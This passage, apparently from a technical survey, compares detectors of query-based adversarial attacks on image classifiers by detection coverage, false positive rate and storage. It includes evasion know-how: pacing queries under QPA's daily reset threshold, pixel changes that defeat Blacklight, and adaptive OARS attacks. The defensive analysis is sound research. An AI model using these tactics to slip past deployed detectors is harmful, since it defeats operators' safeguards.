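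In tests with six ordinary attacks on four datasets, QPA's average detection coverage was 96%, compared with 71% for Blacklight and 77% for PIHA. Its largest gains were on ImageNet, where it flagged 99% of the queries from both the Boundary Attack and SurFree, while Blacklight missed nearly all of them. Its weakest result was 76% for QEBA on CIFAR-10, where Blacklight reached 95%.

QPA's false positive rate averaged 0.04%, and Blacklight's averaged 0.77%. QPA's advantage was usually smaller than this difference, because Blacklight's average includes one result of 13% on MNIST. In every other test, Blacklight's rate was at most 0.14%.

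Attacks using OARS succeeded against QPA in about 4% of cases. The ordinary Square Attack succeeded much more often in tests by Ali and colleagues, which suggests that the success rate depends heavily on the attack and the query budget.

QPA also takes longer to detect attacks, because its neural network needs a group of queries of a certain size before it can recognise a pattern. It first flagged an attack after 20 queries on average, compared with 5 for Blacklight. It flagged the Square Attack on CIFAR-10 after 18. Without a defence, that attack needed an average of 390 queries in these tests but only 17 in the tests by Wang and colleagues, so in their setup the attack would often finish before QPA flagged it.

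The delay matters more because QPA clears its history every 24 hours. In tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, HopSkipJump needed 1,246 queries on CIFAR-10, and QPA first flagged it after about 19. An attacker who stopped after 18 answers each day would finish in about 69 days, compared with three years against Blacklight with daily resets. Li, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that resets may help long-running attacks. Between resets, QPA saves memory by moving all but the highest-scoring groups to disk.

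### An encoder trained for attack queries

Chen and colleagues trained their encoder only on everyday image changes, such as rotation and shifts in brightness. Wang and colleagues trained AdvQDet's encoder to place altered copies of an image close together, even when an attack made the alterations.

AdvQDet still compares single pairs of queries, so it can flag an attack's second query, whereas QPA can't flag an attack until a group of queries has formed. AdvQDet withstood OARS in its designers' tests, but not the later patch attack by Ali and colleagues.

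Any encoder that learns to ignore small changes can produce false matches like AdvQDet's between different speed limit signs. A defender can check for them before using an encoder by measuring the distances between legitimate images from different classes. If many of these distances are below τ, the encoder is discarding details that the classifier needs, and the defender has to lower τ or retrain the encoder.

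### The time pattern of the model's scores

The detector that Lee and colleagues published in June 2026 uses a loose threshold in its first phase, which produces extra false matches, and tries to remove them in its second phase.

The first phase resembles Blacklight but sorts pixel values into buckets 80 wide instead of 50 and adds random rounding. Lee and colleagues had found that changing a few scattered pixels can alter all the windows that Blacklight compares while leaving the picture almost the same. The Boundary Attack evaded Blacklight this way. Random rounding occasionally moves a value up to the next bucket, which makes it harder for an attacker to learn which changes avoid a match.

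Once the first phase has found at least 15 similar queries, the second phase tracks the classifier's score for the class it gave to the first query across the whole sequence. An attacker uses earlier answers to choose later queries, so the scores tend to follow a pattern over time. Lee and colleagues expect the scores of similar but innocent images to vary independently.

They check this with the Ljung-Box test, a standard test for patterns in a series:

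Q = n(n + 2) Σ rₖ² / (n − k), summed over k from 1 to h

Here n is the number of queries, rₖ is the correlation between each score and the score k queries earlier, and h is the largest k tested. The detector flags the sequence if independent scores would produce a Q at least this large less than 2.5% of the time. With 15 queries and h = 1, a correlation of 0.6 gives Q = 6.6 and a probability of about 1%, so the detector flags the sequence. It would not flag a sequence with a correlation of 0.2, which gives Q = 0.7 and a probability of about 39%.

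Lee and colleagues chose the 2.5% limit using the Square Attack and random images. At this limit the test detected every attack sequence of 15 queries and wrongly flagged 2% of the legitimate sequences. At a limit of 1%, it detected only 52% of the attack sequences.

For the main test, they inserted the first 50 queries from each of 20 attack runs into a stream of 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 stills from surveillance cameras. They did this for five attacks. The table gives the average true positive rate, which here is the same as detection coverage, and the average false positive rate:

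| Detector | True positives, CIFAR-10 | False positives, CIFAR-10 | True positives, ImageNet | False positives, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-phase detector | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |
| Blacklight, default settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |

The paper's summary gives 6% as the highest false positive rate, but that is the ImageNet average. Rates for individual attacks ranged from 3% to 9%. At one point, the paper also defines the true and false positive rates as shares of the flagged queries. Those shares would add up to 100%, but the reported rates don't, so the usual definitions must apply.

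The stills made up 29% of the legitimate queries, and Lee and colleagues found that they caused most of Blacklight's false positives. A service that receives fewer such images would have lower false positive rates with both detectors. Even so, 6% is 60 times the 0.1% that most designers aim for.

Lee and colleagues shuffled the legitimate queries in this test, which would remove any pattern over time from the camera stills. A separate test with 100 sequences of successive stills is therefore more informative. The two-phase detector flagged none of them, but with so few sequences the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. A car driving slowly through the picture or fading evening light could also make the scores drift steadily, as they do in an attack.

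Using only the first 50 queries of each attack also leaves out its later stages. HopSkipJump's first search along a line moves the scores in a clear direction, but the scores within its later batches of random queries may show no pattern.

The evidence on adaptive attacks covers only the first phase. In tests on 20 images from each dataset, OARS with the Boundary Attack or HopSkipJump never succeeded within 50,000 queries. But this version of OARS may have been unusually weak, because Blacklight also stopped all of these attacks on CIFAR-10, while in other groups' tests OARS usually defeated Blacklight. On ImageNet, the attacks succeeded against Blacklight in 35% and 55% of cases.

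The test does not show that random rounding helps. The attacks failed just as often without it, and OARS settled on slightly smaller changes when rounding was random. The wider buckets probably explain most of the improvement over Blacklight. Lee and colleagues did not test an attacker who tries to hide the time pattern from the second phase.

### What each addition requires

All five detectors need more preparation than a plain distance check, and most need recorded attacks for training or tuning:

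| Detector | Preparation | Information used | Storage | Designers' test with an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalProtect | Labelled attacks and the classifier's training data | Feature vectors | 10,000 vectors | Capped additions with removals, on two of three datasets |
| GWAD with screener | Recorded runs of six attacks | Images in order | 256 delta similarities and 128 bytes per recent image | OARS, unrelated queries and varied noise, tested separately |
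| QPA | Recorded attacks for each dataset | Image hashes and the links between them | Suspicious groups in memory, the rest on disk | OARS |
| AdvQDet | Altered images to train the encoder | Image encodings | One encoding per query | OARS |
| Two-phase detector | Square Attack runs to set the thresholds | Images, class scores and their order | Up to about 25 megabytes in tests | OARS against the first phase only |

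The two-phase detector needs the classifier's scores, but a company that returns only labels to users can still use it with internal access to the scores. The other four can work without scores.

Training on recorded attacks makes it hard to predict how a detector will handle a new one. GWAD recognised QEBA and SurFree without being trained on them, but both resemble the attacks in its training data, which also estimate directions or follow geometric patterns. The Square Attack does neither, and GWAD failed against it. A defender should therefore keep at least one very different kind of attack out of the training data and test the detector on it.

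GWAD (with its screener), QPA and the two-phase detector each run two stages in series and report an attack only if both stages flag it. This keeps false positives down. If the first stage flags 10% of legitimate queries and the second wrongly confirms 2% of those, the overall false positive rate is 0.2%. But it also means that an attacker needs to evade only one of the two stages.

A defender could instead flag a query if either of two detectors flags it. The attacker would then have to evade both, but the false positive rates could add up, so two detectors with a rate of 0.1% each might together flag 0.2% of legitimate queries. MalProtect lies between these arrangements, because its decision model weighs all the scores and one very high score can outweigh several normal ones. In each case, the defender has to measure the false positive rate of the combined system, because the separate rates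 don't show how often the parts make mistakes on the same queries.
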